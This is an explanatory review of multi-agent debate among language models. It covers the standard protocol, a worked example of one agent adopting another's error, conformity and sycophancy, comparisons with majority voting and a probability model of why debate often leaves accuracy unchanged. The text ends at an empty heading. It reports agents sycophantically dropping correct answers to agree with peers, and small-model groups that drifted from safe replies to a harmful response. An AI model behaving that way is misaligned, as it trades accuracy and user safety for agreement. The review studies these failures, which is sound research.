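# How Flawed Reasoning Spreads Between Agents in Multi-Agent Debate

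## How multi-agent debate works and how an error passes between agents

Multi-agent debate is a technique for improving the answers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question. Each model, called an agent, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. A pass in which every agent answers is called a round. After two or more rounds, the final answer is usually the one most agents give.

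Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave the technique its standard form and reported gains on arithmetic and reasoning tests. Debate is meant to help an agent notice its mistakes by comparing its solution with another agent's. But an agent with a correct solution also reads the wrong ones and can adopt one of them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates in which the group ended up less accurate than a plain vote on its members' first answers. The technique has still spread quickly. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies, 14 of them from 2023 and 70 from 2025, even though their last search was in July of that year.

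### The standard protocol

Each agent first receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing the other agents' responses. Wynn and colleagues call this round 0, while Du and colleagues call it round 1. In the next round, each agent gets the question again, along with its own last response and those of its peers. Wynn and colleagues' prompt asks the agent to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine its own solution and theirs, and give an updated answer. They followed the wording of Du and colleagues, whose prompt for mathematical word problems has "additional information" instead. The word "advice" can make the peers' reasoning sound more reliable than it is, but the request to examine every solution leaves room for disagreement. After a fixed number of exchanges (two in this case), the majority answer becomes the final answer.

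In symbols, let q be the question, Mᵢ the model behind agent i, and rᵢ(t) the whole response, reasoning and answer together, that agent i gives in round t. Then

rᵢ(0) ~ Mᵢ(q)

rᵢ(t) ~ Mᵢ(q, rᵢ(t−1), {rⱼ(t−1) : j ≠ i}) for t = 1, …, T

In the second line, an agent's new response depends on the question, its own last response, and those of all the other agents. The sign ~ means that the model draws its response from a range of possible ones, so the same agent may answer the same prompt differently on a second try. An agent can therefore change its answer in round 1 without being influenced by its peers.

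When T = 0, the agents answer independently and vote without seeing each other's answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) treat majority voting as this special case, which makes it the basic comparison for any debate. When all the agents are copies of one model, this vote is called self-consistency, which means sampling the model several times and taking the most common answer.

The response rⱼ contains a peer's argument as well as its conclusion. Motger and colleagues found that 86.1% of debate designs pass messages on verbatim and that 72.2% connect every agent to every other. A faulty step therefore usually reaches the whole group at once, unaltered.

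The rule above describes simultaneous debate, in which all agents revise at once from the previous round. The algorithm in *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) holds each agent's response in a buffer and adds the buffer to the agents' chat histories only after all of them have responded. In sequential debate, the agents speak in turn. In the version defined in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), an agent sees this round's responses from those that have already spoken and last round's from those that have not. Motger and colleagues counted 47.0% of designs as simultaneous and 42.4% as sequential.

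Some sequential debates have no independent first round. In the experiments in *When Order Matters* (2026), the agents take turns from the beginning, so only the first speaker's first answer is independent. A mistake in that answer reaches the other agents before they have given their own. The other agents' first answers also can't be used to measure how accurate they are alone.

All of this is peer debate, where the agents who argue also revise their answers and vote. In judged debate, agents argue for answers they have been assigned, and a separate judge, either a person or another model, decides between them. Wynn and colleagues trace this form to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who wanted a way to supervise AI systems on questions that are hard for the supervisor to check. The debaters try to expose each other's weak points to the judge, and the method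 can work without any debater changing its answer. Some designs mix the two forms. Motger and colleagues put 39.1% of designs under a judge's authority and 52.3% under collective decision, but their judge category also includes groups whose agents chose their own answers.

### One misreading, followed through a debate

The following debate uses a real problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems on which researchers often test debate. The responses are invented rather than taken from models.

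Mark is comparing two venues for a party. The first charges a flat 200 dollars, and food would cost him another 5 dollars per guest. The second charges 25 dollars per guest, including food. For how many guests do the two venues cost the same?

Agent A writes 200 + 5x = 25x, so 20x = 200 and x = 10. With ten guests, each venue costs 250 dollars. Agent B misreads the problem by overlooking the food, writes 200 = 25x, and solves that equation correctly to get x = 8. With eight guests, the first venue costs 240 dollars and the second costs 200.

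In round 1, A generates its next response from text that includes B's solution. Suppose B defended its equation by pointing out that the first venue charges the same fee however many guests attend, which is true and stated almost word for word in the problem. If A checks B's solution line by line, it will find that the quoted fact and the division are both correct. To find the mistake, A has to return to the question and check what the equation leaves out. An omission like this is much harder to notice than an arithmetic error.

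Leaving aside new wrong answers, the next round can go as follows.

| Round 1 | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 10 | 8 |
| Correction: B takes over A's equation | 10 | 10 |
| Adoption: A takes over B's equation | 8 | 8 |
| Swap: each takes over the other's | 8 | 10 |

The swap happens because the agents revise simultaneously, so each responds to an answer that the other is abandoning. It can't happen if they speak in turn. If A moves from 10 to 8 first, B then reads an answer that matches its own, and A no longer holds a 10 for B to adopt.

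Adoption leads to the worst outcome. In round 2, A's prompt contains its own solution and B's, and both use 200 = 25x. Under the update rule, the correct equation is no longer in the exchange, and the 5 dollars appear only in the question. Where agents keep the whole chat history, as in *ChatEval*, the old equation is still in the text, but no agent defends it. The agents no longer disagree, so they have lost that reason to recheck their work. Some debates would stop here because they end on consensus, as Motger and colleagues found for 20.6% of the 97 designs with an explicit decision rule.

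A transcript in an appendix by Du and colleagues shows something close to this. One agent had the right answer, 40, while its partner had misread the phrase "overstated by 20%". The first agent called the partner's reading wrong but then adopted its calculation anyway, and both finished on 38. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an agent can recognise an error and still adopt it. Du and colleagues also listed as a limitation of the method that agents can agree on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it.

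With more agents, a vote can keep one agent's change from altering the group's answer, but it doesn't always. If a third agent, C, also starts at 10, the vote at round 0 gives 10. If only A then changes its answer to 8, the vote gives 8, so a single change has overturned a correct majority.

Comparing an agent's answer before and after an exchange gives four possible transitions:

- Correct to correct: the agent keeps a right answer.
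- Correct to wrong: a harmful flip, such as A's move from 10 to 8.
- Wrong to correct: a corrective flip, such as B's move from 8 to 10.
- Wrong to wrong: the agent repeats its error or exchanges it for a different one.

The last of these can hide many changes of answer. An agent that switches from one wrong answer to another has responded to something, possibly to a peer, but its accuracy hasn't changed.

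### Conformity and sycophancy

B's argument may have caused A's harmful flip, B's disagreement alone may have caused it, or A might have changed its answer on any second request. The explanation based on disagreement alone is called conformity, which means adopting a peer's answer because peers hold it, whatever the quality of their reasons.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Each agent starts from the same round 0 answer in three parallel conditions. In the first, the self-reflection control, it reconsiders without seeing any peer's response. In the second, it sees the peers' answers without their reasoning, and in the third, it sees both. The paper defines strict conformity as keeping the original answer in the first condition but switching to a peer's answer in the second. In the venue problem, A would conform if it stayed at 10 when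 reconsidering alone but switched to 8 after seeing only B's "8". If A stayed at 10 in both of those conditions and switched only after reading B's equation, the paper would call that reasoning-only peer adoption.

Conformity in this sense isn't always a fault. An agent that moves from 8 to the correct answer, 10, because its peers say 10 has conformed and is better off. Hao and colleagues count harmful and beneficial adoptions separately, and they relate their conditions to an old distinction in social psychology between normative influence (going along with a group) and informational influence (learning from it). The match is loose because a bare answer is also information. If an agent's peers are usually right, three of them answering 8 is a fair reason to doubt 10.

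Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. Researchers first studied it in conversations with human users. Wynn and colleagues suggest that it may come from training on human feedback and carry over to conversations with other models. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in debate as agreeing with another agent so excessively that harmony takes priority over the task. A debater is sycophantic when it gives up a correct answer to agree with a wrong one, and a judge is sycophantic when it echoes a confident or polished response without assessing the content.

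Conformity and sycophancy are overlapping terms. Conformity, as Hao and colleagues measure it, is a pattern in the answers, while sycophancy is a disposition that might produce that pattern and is harder to observe. Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, rate how far each revised response showed independent reasoning or merely repeated the others, so their score depends on that model's judgment.

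Their companion measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates that begin with disagreement and at least one correct agent. It is the share of those debates that don't end with every agent correct. A debate in which A answers 10 throughout and B never changes its answer therefore counts as a collapse. A high rate shows that groups often failed to agree on the correct answer, but not necessarily that agents abandoned it.

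### Why a strong agent has more to lose

Whatever causes the flips, their effect on accuracy is a matter of bookkeeping. Let p be the share of answers that are correct before the exchange. The harmful rate is the share of those correct answers that turn wrong, and the corrective rate is the share of wrong answers that turn right. Out of N answers, the exchange destroys pN × harmful rate and repairs (1 − p)N × corrective rate. Dividing by N gives

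change in accuracy = (1 − p) × corrective rate − p × harmful rate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived an equivalent formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), and Zhang states it in this form in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026). Both papers study models that revise their own work without peers, but the formula also applies to debate because it doesn't depend on what prompted the revision. It holds for one agent over many questions or for the group's majority answer, provided that p and the two rates all refer to that agent or all refer to the majority answer.

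An agent that is right 90% of the time loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy at a harmful rate of 5%. Only a tenth of its answers are wrong, so it must correct 45% of them to make up the loss. An agent that is right half the time and has the same harmful rate needs a corrective rate of only 5%. In general, to break even, an agent with accuracy p needs a corrective rate p/(1 − p) times its harmful rate. That factor is 1 at an accuracy of 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

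Figures from Yang and colleagues show the effect in real models, again without peers. When revising its answers on GSM8K, Llama3-8B changed 8.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones, while GPT-4 Turbo did so for only 3.2%. Yet Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. This is partly because Llama3-8B corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers and GPT-4 Turbo only 23.9%. But even at Llama3-8B's correction rate, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy would have fallen by about 0.1 percentage points, because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

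The strong agent, the one with the higher accuracy alone, faces a further difficulty in debate because a peer can supply a correct answer only if it has one. Suppose the strong agent is right 90% of the time and its weaker partner is right on 30% of the questions the strong agent misses. If the strong agent corrects itself only by adopting the partner's answers, its corrective rate can't exceed 30%. Even if it recognises every correct answer the partner offers, it still ends 1.5 points down at a harmful rate of 5%. It might also work out the right answer from a wrong but suggestive attempt, which would raise the limit somewhat.

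Further rounds compound the effect of these rates. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models this for a single model that revises repeatedly and sees only its latest answer each time. If the two rates stay fixed, accuracy moves towards corrective rate / (corrective rate + harmful rate), regardless of where it started. With a harmful rate of 5% and a corrective rate of 20%, an agent that starts at 90% accuracy falls to 87.5% after one round and about 85.6% after two, on its way to 80%. An agent that starts at 50% rises towards 80%. In a debate, the rates are unlikely to stay fixed, because every round changes the messages agents receive from their peers. For example, once A has switched to 8, B can no longer learn about the 5 dollars from any message.

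## The first debate experiments and the later comparisons with voting

Du and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments mainly on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. It made many mistakes on school-level problems, so debate had room to improve its accuracy. In most tests, three copies of the model debated and revised their answers once. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% after debate on short arithmetic expressions, from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The share of correct facts in short biographies of computer scientists rose from 66.0% to 73.8%.

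Two of their other baselines help explain the GSM8K gain. An agent that reconsidered its own answer alone scored 75.0%, slightly less than a single answer, so a second attempt doesn't seem to account for the improvement. But a majority vote among agents that never saw each other's work scored 81.0%, so half of the eight-point gain required no exchange. The other half is four of the 100 test problems, and each score has a standard error of nearly four points. Debate also used more computation, since three agents answering twice produce six responses, while a vote among three agents produces only three.

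The best evidence that the exchange itself helps comes from questions that every agent first answered wrong. A vote can only choose among the answers given, so it fails on all of these questions. Du and colleagues printed transcripts in which the agents all started with wrong answers and reached the correct one through debate, but the transcripts don't show how often this happens. It can happen when the agents make different mistakes. One may set up the problem correctly and make an arithmetic error, while another calculates correctly from a wrong equation.

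Du and colleagues also paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17 when they debated. The stronger agent did better with a weaker partner than alone, but a difference of three problems is too small to establish a pattern.

Du and colleagues found that their agents tended to agree readily, which they thought might come from training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates ended in confident wrong answers, which the researchers attributed partly to models' failure to express uncertainty. In the venue problem, if B presents its faulty equation as firmly as A presents the correct one, A can't tell from B's tone which of them to trust.

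### What a debate has to beat

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and its attempts are independent. A majority of three attempts is then right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 73.3% of the time. If three agents reach 65% after a debate, they are five points more accurate than a single attempt but only 0.2 points more accurate than a vote without debate. Real samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so voting helps less than this, but measurements of the benefit of debate still have to account for the gain from voting.

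The instructions given to the single agent matter too. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, a paper they later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. They gave each debate method about six model calls per question. The single agent answered either directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step", known as chain-of-thought prompting. Self-consistency also used step-by-step answers. These are some of the accuracies for GPT-4o-mini, in percent, with the method of Du and colleagues in the last column:

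| Benchmark | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| MATH | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |

On MMLU, debate scores 9.4 points higher than a direct answer but 7.4 points lower than self-consistency, so comparing it only with a direct answer would make it look like a large success. With GPT-4o-mini, the five debate methods beat the direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, consistent with the earlier favourable reports. Against step-by-step answers, no method won in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A win required a statistically significant difference, and Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times, so many of the remaining cases were ties.

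Debate did win on some benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it beat both self-consistency and the single agent. The paper's text says that this debate method did worse than step-by-step answers on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but in the paper's results it is ahead on GSM8K and MATH. AgentVerse, a system with assigned roles and a judge, scored 85.6% on the programming test HumanEval, against 78.1% for a step-by-step answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply self-consistency to programming, where two correct programs can differ, so a simple vote doesn't work.

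Some of debate's deficit on MMLU may also come from differences in prompts rather than from the exchange between agents. The step-by-step instruction alone added 15.4 points to the single agent's MMLU score, and Zhang and colleagues ran each debate method from its developers' own code. If the prompts in that code led agents to reason less carefully in their first answers, debate would have started at a disadvantage before the agents saw each other's answers.

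### How much tuning can change

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, had already found that results depended heavily on settings. They used GPT-3.5 for every method on seven multiple-choice datasets and recorded the cost in dollars, but did not equalize spending across methods. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, the best version of Du and colleagues' debate scored 64%. Self-consistency and the single agent each reached 60% at best. Medprompt, which combines several answers without debate, scored 65% and cost less.

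These are the best scores from many configurations, so methods with more settings to try had an advantage. Smit and colleagues therefore also tested each method with settings chosen on other datasets of the same kind. On the medical datasets, every method except Multi-Persona beat the single agent, and self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest. On the non-medical datasets, only Multi-Persona and self-consistency beat the single agent.

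Multi-Persona is a form of judged debate in which an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" disputes it, and a judge decides. It was the worst method on MedQA until Smit and colleagues told the devil to agree 90% of the time. Changing the agreement level improved accuracy by about 15% on a subset of 376 MedQA questions, and with the 90% setting Multi-Persona was the best method on the full dataset. Smit and colleagues had chosen the setting using questions from the same dataset, which somewhat inflates the result. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but transferred poorly to Mixtral 8x7B.

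This looks like the opposite of Du and colleagues' experience with stubborn agents, but the devil was originally meant to contradict even correct answers. On CIAR, a set of 50 arithmetic problems designed to make the intuitive answer wrong, Multi-Persona did better with more disagreement. That fits the accuracy formula, because routinely contradicting the first answer loses correct answers when it is usually right and is more useful when it is usually wrong.

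### Giving debate and voting the same budget

A more direct test fixes the number of responses. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, allowed up to 16 per problem, either as independent answers for a vote or divided between agents and rounds. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models that comes in many sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B). On MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, the accuracies in percent were:

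| Model | 2 agents, 8 rounds | 4 agents, 4 rounds | 8 agents, 2 rounds | 16 independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 52.9 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.2 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

Rounds here include the first, independent one. In every row, accuracy rises as more of the budget goes to independent answers and less to revision. Early stopping explains part of this pattern. Debates ended as soon as all agents agreed, which two agents do more easily than eight, so the smaller groups probably used fewer of their 16 responses. Even so, eight agents with a single revision didn't beat the plain vote at any of these sizes. GPT-4o-mini was a narrow exception, at 78.8% with debate and 78.4% with voting.

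Debate did better on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. The 1.5B model went from 2.2% with voting to 4.4% with debate, and the 3B model from 8.9% to 11.1%. The paper describes the 3B model's score as doubling, but in its results only the 1.5B model's score doubled. The test set was two years of AIME, or 60 problems, so 4.4% is fewer than three problems on average. GPT-4o scored 16.7% (ten problems) with voting and 13.3% (eight problems) with debate.

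Debate might help weak models on hard problems because an agent that reads a correct solution may recognise it, whereas a vote will usually discard correct answers when they are rare. Yang and colleagues found that when exactly one of four 3B agents was right at the start on a MATH500 question, the group was right after four rounds of debate 64% of the time. A vote on the initial answers could at best have ended in a tie. So agents can recognise a good argument that only one of them makes, at least when the task allows them to check it. But the 64% figure leaves out the questions on which most agents were right at the start, and on MATH500 as a whole the 3B model gained no more from debate than from voting.

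Counting responses still favours debate in one respect, because it leaves out the text that the agents read. An experiment in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* shows the difference.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three small-model agents with a majority vote on nine independent answers from the same model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, but it had no advantage over the vote. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because its agents kept rereading each other's responses.

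Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, charged debate for this reading. In their set-up, each agent has a fixed window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes. If the question takes q tokens, fixed overhead takes c, and each message from a peer takes m, an agent in a group of n has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning. Take a window of 2,000 tokens, 200 for the question and overhead, and 300 per message. An agent in a group of four has 900 tokens left to reason with, while an agent that answers alone has 1,800. In a group of eight, the messages don't even fit.

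Across five open models, four reasoning tasks and 980 matched settings, self-consistency equalled or beat debate in 93% of cases, while debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. The gap was widest with small context windows and nearly vanished with a large one, so agents running out of room to reason caused much of debate's loss in this comparison. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether peers' arguments misled the agents.

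The result also depends on having reading and reasoning share a context window. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking when each agent had its own context. Qian (2026) reviews the same work in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* and describes mixed results, with debate or other ways of combining answers ahead at some budgets and self-consistency ahead at others. Equal budgets alone therefore don't settle which method is better, because researchers must also decide what counts toward the budget.

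### Harmful flips inside an average gain

Even a real gain over voting wouldn't show that agents don't adopt each other's errors. Suppose a group starts with 77 correct answers out of 100 and ends with 85, as in the GSM8K scores of Du and colleagues. The group could have corrected eight wrong answers and kept all its correct ones, or it could have corrected all 23 wrong answers and changed 15 correct ones, nearly a fifth, to wrong ones.

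In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, corrective flips outnumbered harmful ones in every case, and the mixed groups overturned 63.7% of their initial wrong majorities, against 42.9% for groups of identical models. Debate still didn't beat the nine-answer vote, because it began with only three independent answers and its corrections raised accuracy about as much as the vote's six additional answers did. Choi and colleagues went further and proved that, in an idealised model, debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

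Some debates do introduce more errors than they correct. Smit and colleagues found that Multi-Persona's final answers were, on average, less accurate than the first agent's opening answer. When Yang and colleagues tested 3B agents on harmful requests, they found two cases in which every agent responded safely at first but the group ended with a harmful response. The opposite happened in the transcripts where all the agents started with wrong answers and ended with right ones.

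### Recent results in debate's favour

In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which covers tasks with images as well as text, the standard protocol still beat a single agent's direct and step-by-step answers on most datasets and models. Variants that set agents against each other often did worse, sometimes worse than a single agent. The single-agent baselines don't include a vote, so the standard protocol's gains may again come partly from having several answers.

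Other researchers have tried to improve the exchange itself. Chen, Niu and colleagues (*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, 2025) argue that agents rewarded for winning produce misleading messages, while agents that seek consensus drop useful disagreements too early. They instead ask agents to give each other informative and truthful messages. In tests with pairs of different models, this approach detected errors better than earlier debate protocols. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, 2026) report substantial improvements from simple changes to how diverse the agents are and how they handle confidence.

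In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) attributes many of the disappointing results to debates between similar agents that cooperate too much, and reports significant gains from a deliberately diverse set of models. Zhang and colleagues also found that diversity helped, as all five of their debate methods improved when agents drew on different models at random. Pecher's call for more adversarial debate is harder to reconcile with *M3MAD-Bench*, where cooperative agents did better.

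None of the equal-budget comparisons above used the strongest models of late 2026. Qian studied debates among recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, but on 50 opinion questions with no correct answers. Agents ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, even though many of their replies expressed disagreement. This pattern may not hold on factual questions, because an agent has more reason to abandon a calculation that a peer has shown to be wrong than to change an opinion. If it did hold, debate would rarely correct or mislead agents.

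## A probability model of debate: when talk changes accuracy and when it does not

Agents change many of their answers during a debate, but the group often ends up about as accurate as a plain vote. Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents respond only to how many of their peers gave each answer. These agents move towards common answers whether they are right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancel on average.

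### Beliefs as counts

In the model, a question has a fixed set of possible answers, and each agent gives each answer a number called a count. In the venue problem, an agent might give a count of 3 to the correct answer, 10, and a count of 2 to the wrong answer, 8. Its belief in the correct answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is 3/5, or 60%. The total, A, measures how firmly the agent holds its belief. An agent with counts of 30 and 20 also believes in the correct answer at 60%, but a few peers will hardly change its belief.

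To answer, the agent makes two random draws. It first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. With counts of 3 and 2, the draw might be 70/30 or 45/55, while with 30 and 20 it will usually be close to 60/40. The agent then draws an answer using those probabilities. Over many attempts, each answer's frequency matches its share of the counts, so the agent gives the answer "10" 60% of the time. The draws represent the randomness in a language model's responses.

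After each round of debate, an agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it, itself included. Suppose three agents all start with a count of 3 for the answer 10 and 2 for the answer 8. If two of them answer 10 and one answers 8, each agent's counts become 5 and 3, which gives a 62.5% belief in 10. This process closely resembles the Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour, so a colour drawn early becomes more likely to be drawn again.

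### Why the expected belief stays the same

Let p be an agent's belief in the correct answer. Suppose it reads n answers, its own among them, from agents whose average belief is p̄. On average, n × p̄ of those answers are correct, so

expected new belief = (Ap + np̄) / (A + n)

If p̄ equals p, the right-hand side becomes p(A + n)/(A + n), which is p. This is the paper's Theorem 2, and it holds exactly when p̄ = p, meaning that the agents an agent reads, itself included, believe in the correct answer on average as strongly as that agent does. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets, is called a martingale.

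The condition has to hold in every round. Choi and colleagues prove that it does when all agents start with the same counts and read everyone's answers, because they add the same numbers to their counts and stay identical. It also holds for agents that read only their own answers, and for separate groups of identical agents. It can fail when agents that start out identical form a line or a ring and see only their neighbours' answers, because they add different numbers and their counts diverge.

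In the example, the three agents can produce zero, one, two or three correct answers, which takes their belief in the correct answer to 37.5%, 50%, 62.5% or 75%. The chances of these outcomes are 6.4%, 28.8%, 43.2% and 21.6%, and the weighted average is again 60%. Any single debate can therefore raise or lower that belief, and a first round that lowers it makes wrong answers more likely in the next round.

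The theorem is about the accuracy of individual agents, and the group's vote can still become less accurate. The following calculation uses the same numbers but isn't in the paper. As in the earlier voting example, three independent agents who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. If they vote again after one exchange, the majority is correct 64.2% of the time, averaged over the four outcomes. No agent has become less accurate on average, but their beliefs have moved together, so a run of wrong answers in the first round now affects all three votes.

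Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) quantify this loss of independence in *Learning from Self-Debate*. In their bound on the vote's error, N agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.7 independent voters. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar loss in experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, where the number of effectively independent voters fell over twelve rounds of debate. Three rounds of debate brought limited gains in accuracy and left more groups unanimously wrong than when agents reconsidered their answers alone.

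According to a separate theorem in the paper, a large enough group of independent voters will almost certainly choose the correct answer if it is the most likely one, even if its probability is only 40% and two wrong answers have 30% each. The guarantee is weak for small groups, and in this example it applies only above 300 agents. By the same logic, if a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose it.

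### How well the prediction fits

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama3.1-8B on seven benchmarks. With Qwen, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, a vote without debate 76.9%, and a two-round debate 73.8%. With Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.3%. Voting therefore accounts for all of debate's gain over a single agent, and the exchange between agents lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with both models.

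To test the martingale, they tracked the agents' average individual accuracy from round to round. The table compares these averages for Qwen, in percent, with the accuracy of one agent working alone and of the group.

| Benchmark | One agent alone | Average agent, round 1 | Average agent, round 5 | Group after 5 rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 | 67.0 | 99.0 |
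| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 83.3 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 40.5 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF (human preferences) | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 50.7 | 48.7 |

The paper describes the round-by-round averages as essentially flat. That is fair for four benchmarks, but the average on formal logic fell by nine points. The averages may also leave out the effect of the first exchange, because they begin at round 1 and the paper's notation assigns the answers before any exchange to round 0. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, while the average in round 1 was only 54.0%. If round 1 comes after the first exchange, as the numbering suggests, most of the drop in accuracy on arithmetic happened during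 that exchange. GSM8K shows the same pattern, as do both benchmarks with Llama. On the five multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen's single-agent score and round 1 average are within two points of each other, as the theory predicts.

The arithmetic benchmark also largely determines the overall comparison between debate and voting. On the other six benchmarks, two-round debate with Qwen averaged 73.4%, compared with 73.2% for voting. With Llama, debate still trailed voting by 2.5 points on those six.

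A more direct test was to rerun the next round five times from the same starting point. This was done on a formal logic benchmark, with agents that each saw only some of their peers. In six comparisons, average accuracy before the round differed from the mean of the five reruns by at most 2.3 points. This supports the martingale, but only on one benchmark.

Whether debate beats voting can also depend on how researchers extract the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted GSM8K answers using Du and colleagues' method, Qwen scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting. When they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, Qwen scored 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with voting. Some of the gains in earlier work may therefore have come from answers being formatted more cleanly rather than being correct more often.

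Other same-model debates have changed accuracy. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of one model. In 253 of them, a correct majority turned into a wrong one. The researchers calculated that keeping every group's first majority would have prevented 251 such losses but also 804 corrections, so debate corrected about three majorities for each one it spoiled. Ties inflate this ratio somewhat. When three agents gave three different answers, the researchers picked the "majority" alphabetically, and debate can easily improve on an arbitrary pick.

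The direction of change also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, yet Llama's groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Sonnet's only 2.2%. In the counting model, the number of correct answers in circulation determines which way agents move. Sonnet probably started with more of them, which may explain part of the difference, but the two LLMs may also differ in how well they tell good arguments from bad.

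### Giving correct answers more weight

If debate doesn't change accuracy on average because right and wrong answers count equally, then making right answers count for more should improve it. Choi and colleagues first tested this using the answer key, locking in an agent's answer for the rest of the debate once it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, and its score on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This is a generous upper limit on what such a bias could achieve, because even an agent that just keeps guessing would improve if someone locked in its first correct guess.

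Two versions of debate used the majority answer in place of an answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. After five rounds, these versions reached 75.2% and 75.8% accuracy, well above standard debate but below the 76.9% from a majority vote without debate. This isn't surprising, since both rules keep the group close to its initial vote.

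Zhu and colleagues use confidence instead. Each agent reports a score from 0 to 10 with its answer, and in their version of the model the score determines how much the answer adds to its readers' counts. They prove that belief in the correct answer then rises on average, provided that agents tend to be more confident when they are right. The result depends on this condition because confident errors would lower belief in the correct answer. Language models are often overconfident, so the researchers trained theirs to report better-calibrated scores and to use other agents' scores.

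The trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% on GSM8K after debate, compared with 84.7% for standard debate and 90.8% for a vote, so the training mostly recovered the accuracy that debate had lost. The gain over the vote was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 91.1%.

The other change is to draw ten answers at the start and select the five that differ most. With Qwen, this raised the share of debates that opened with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%, but it doesn't help agents recognise which answer is right.

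### A strong agent and a weak one

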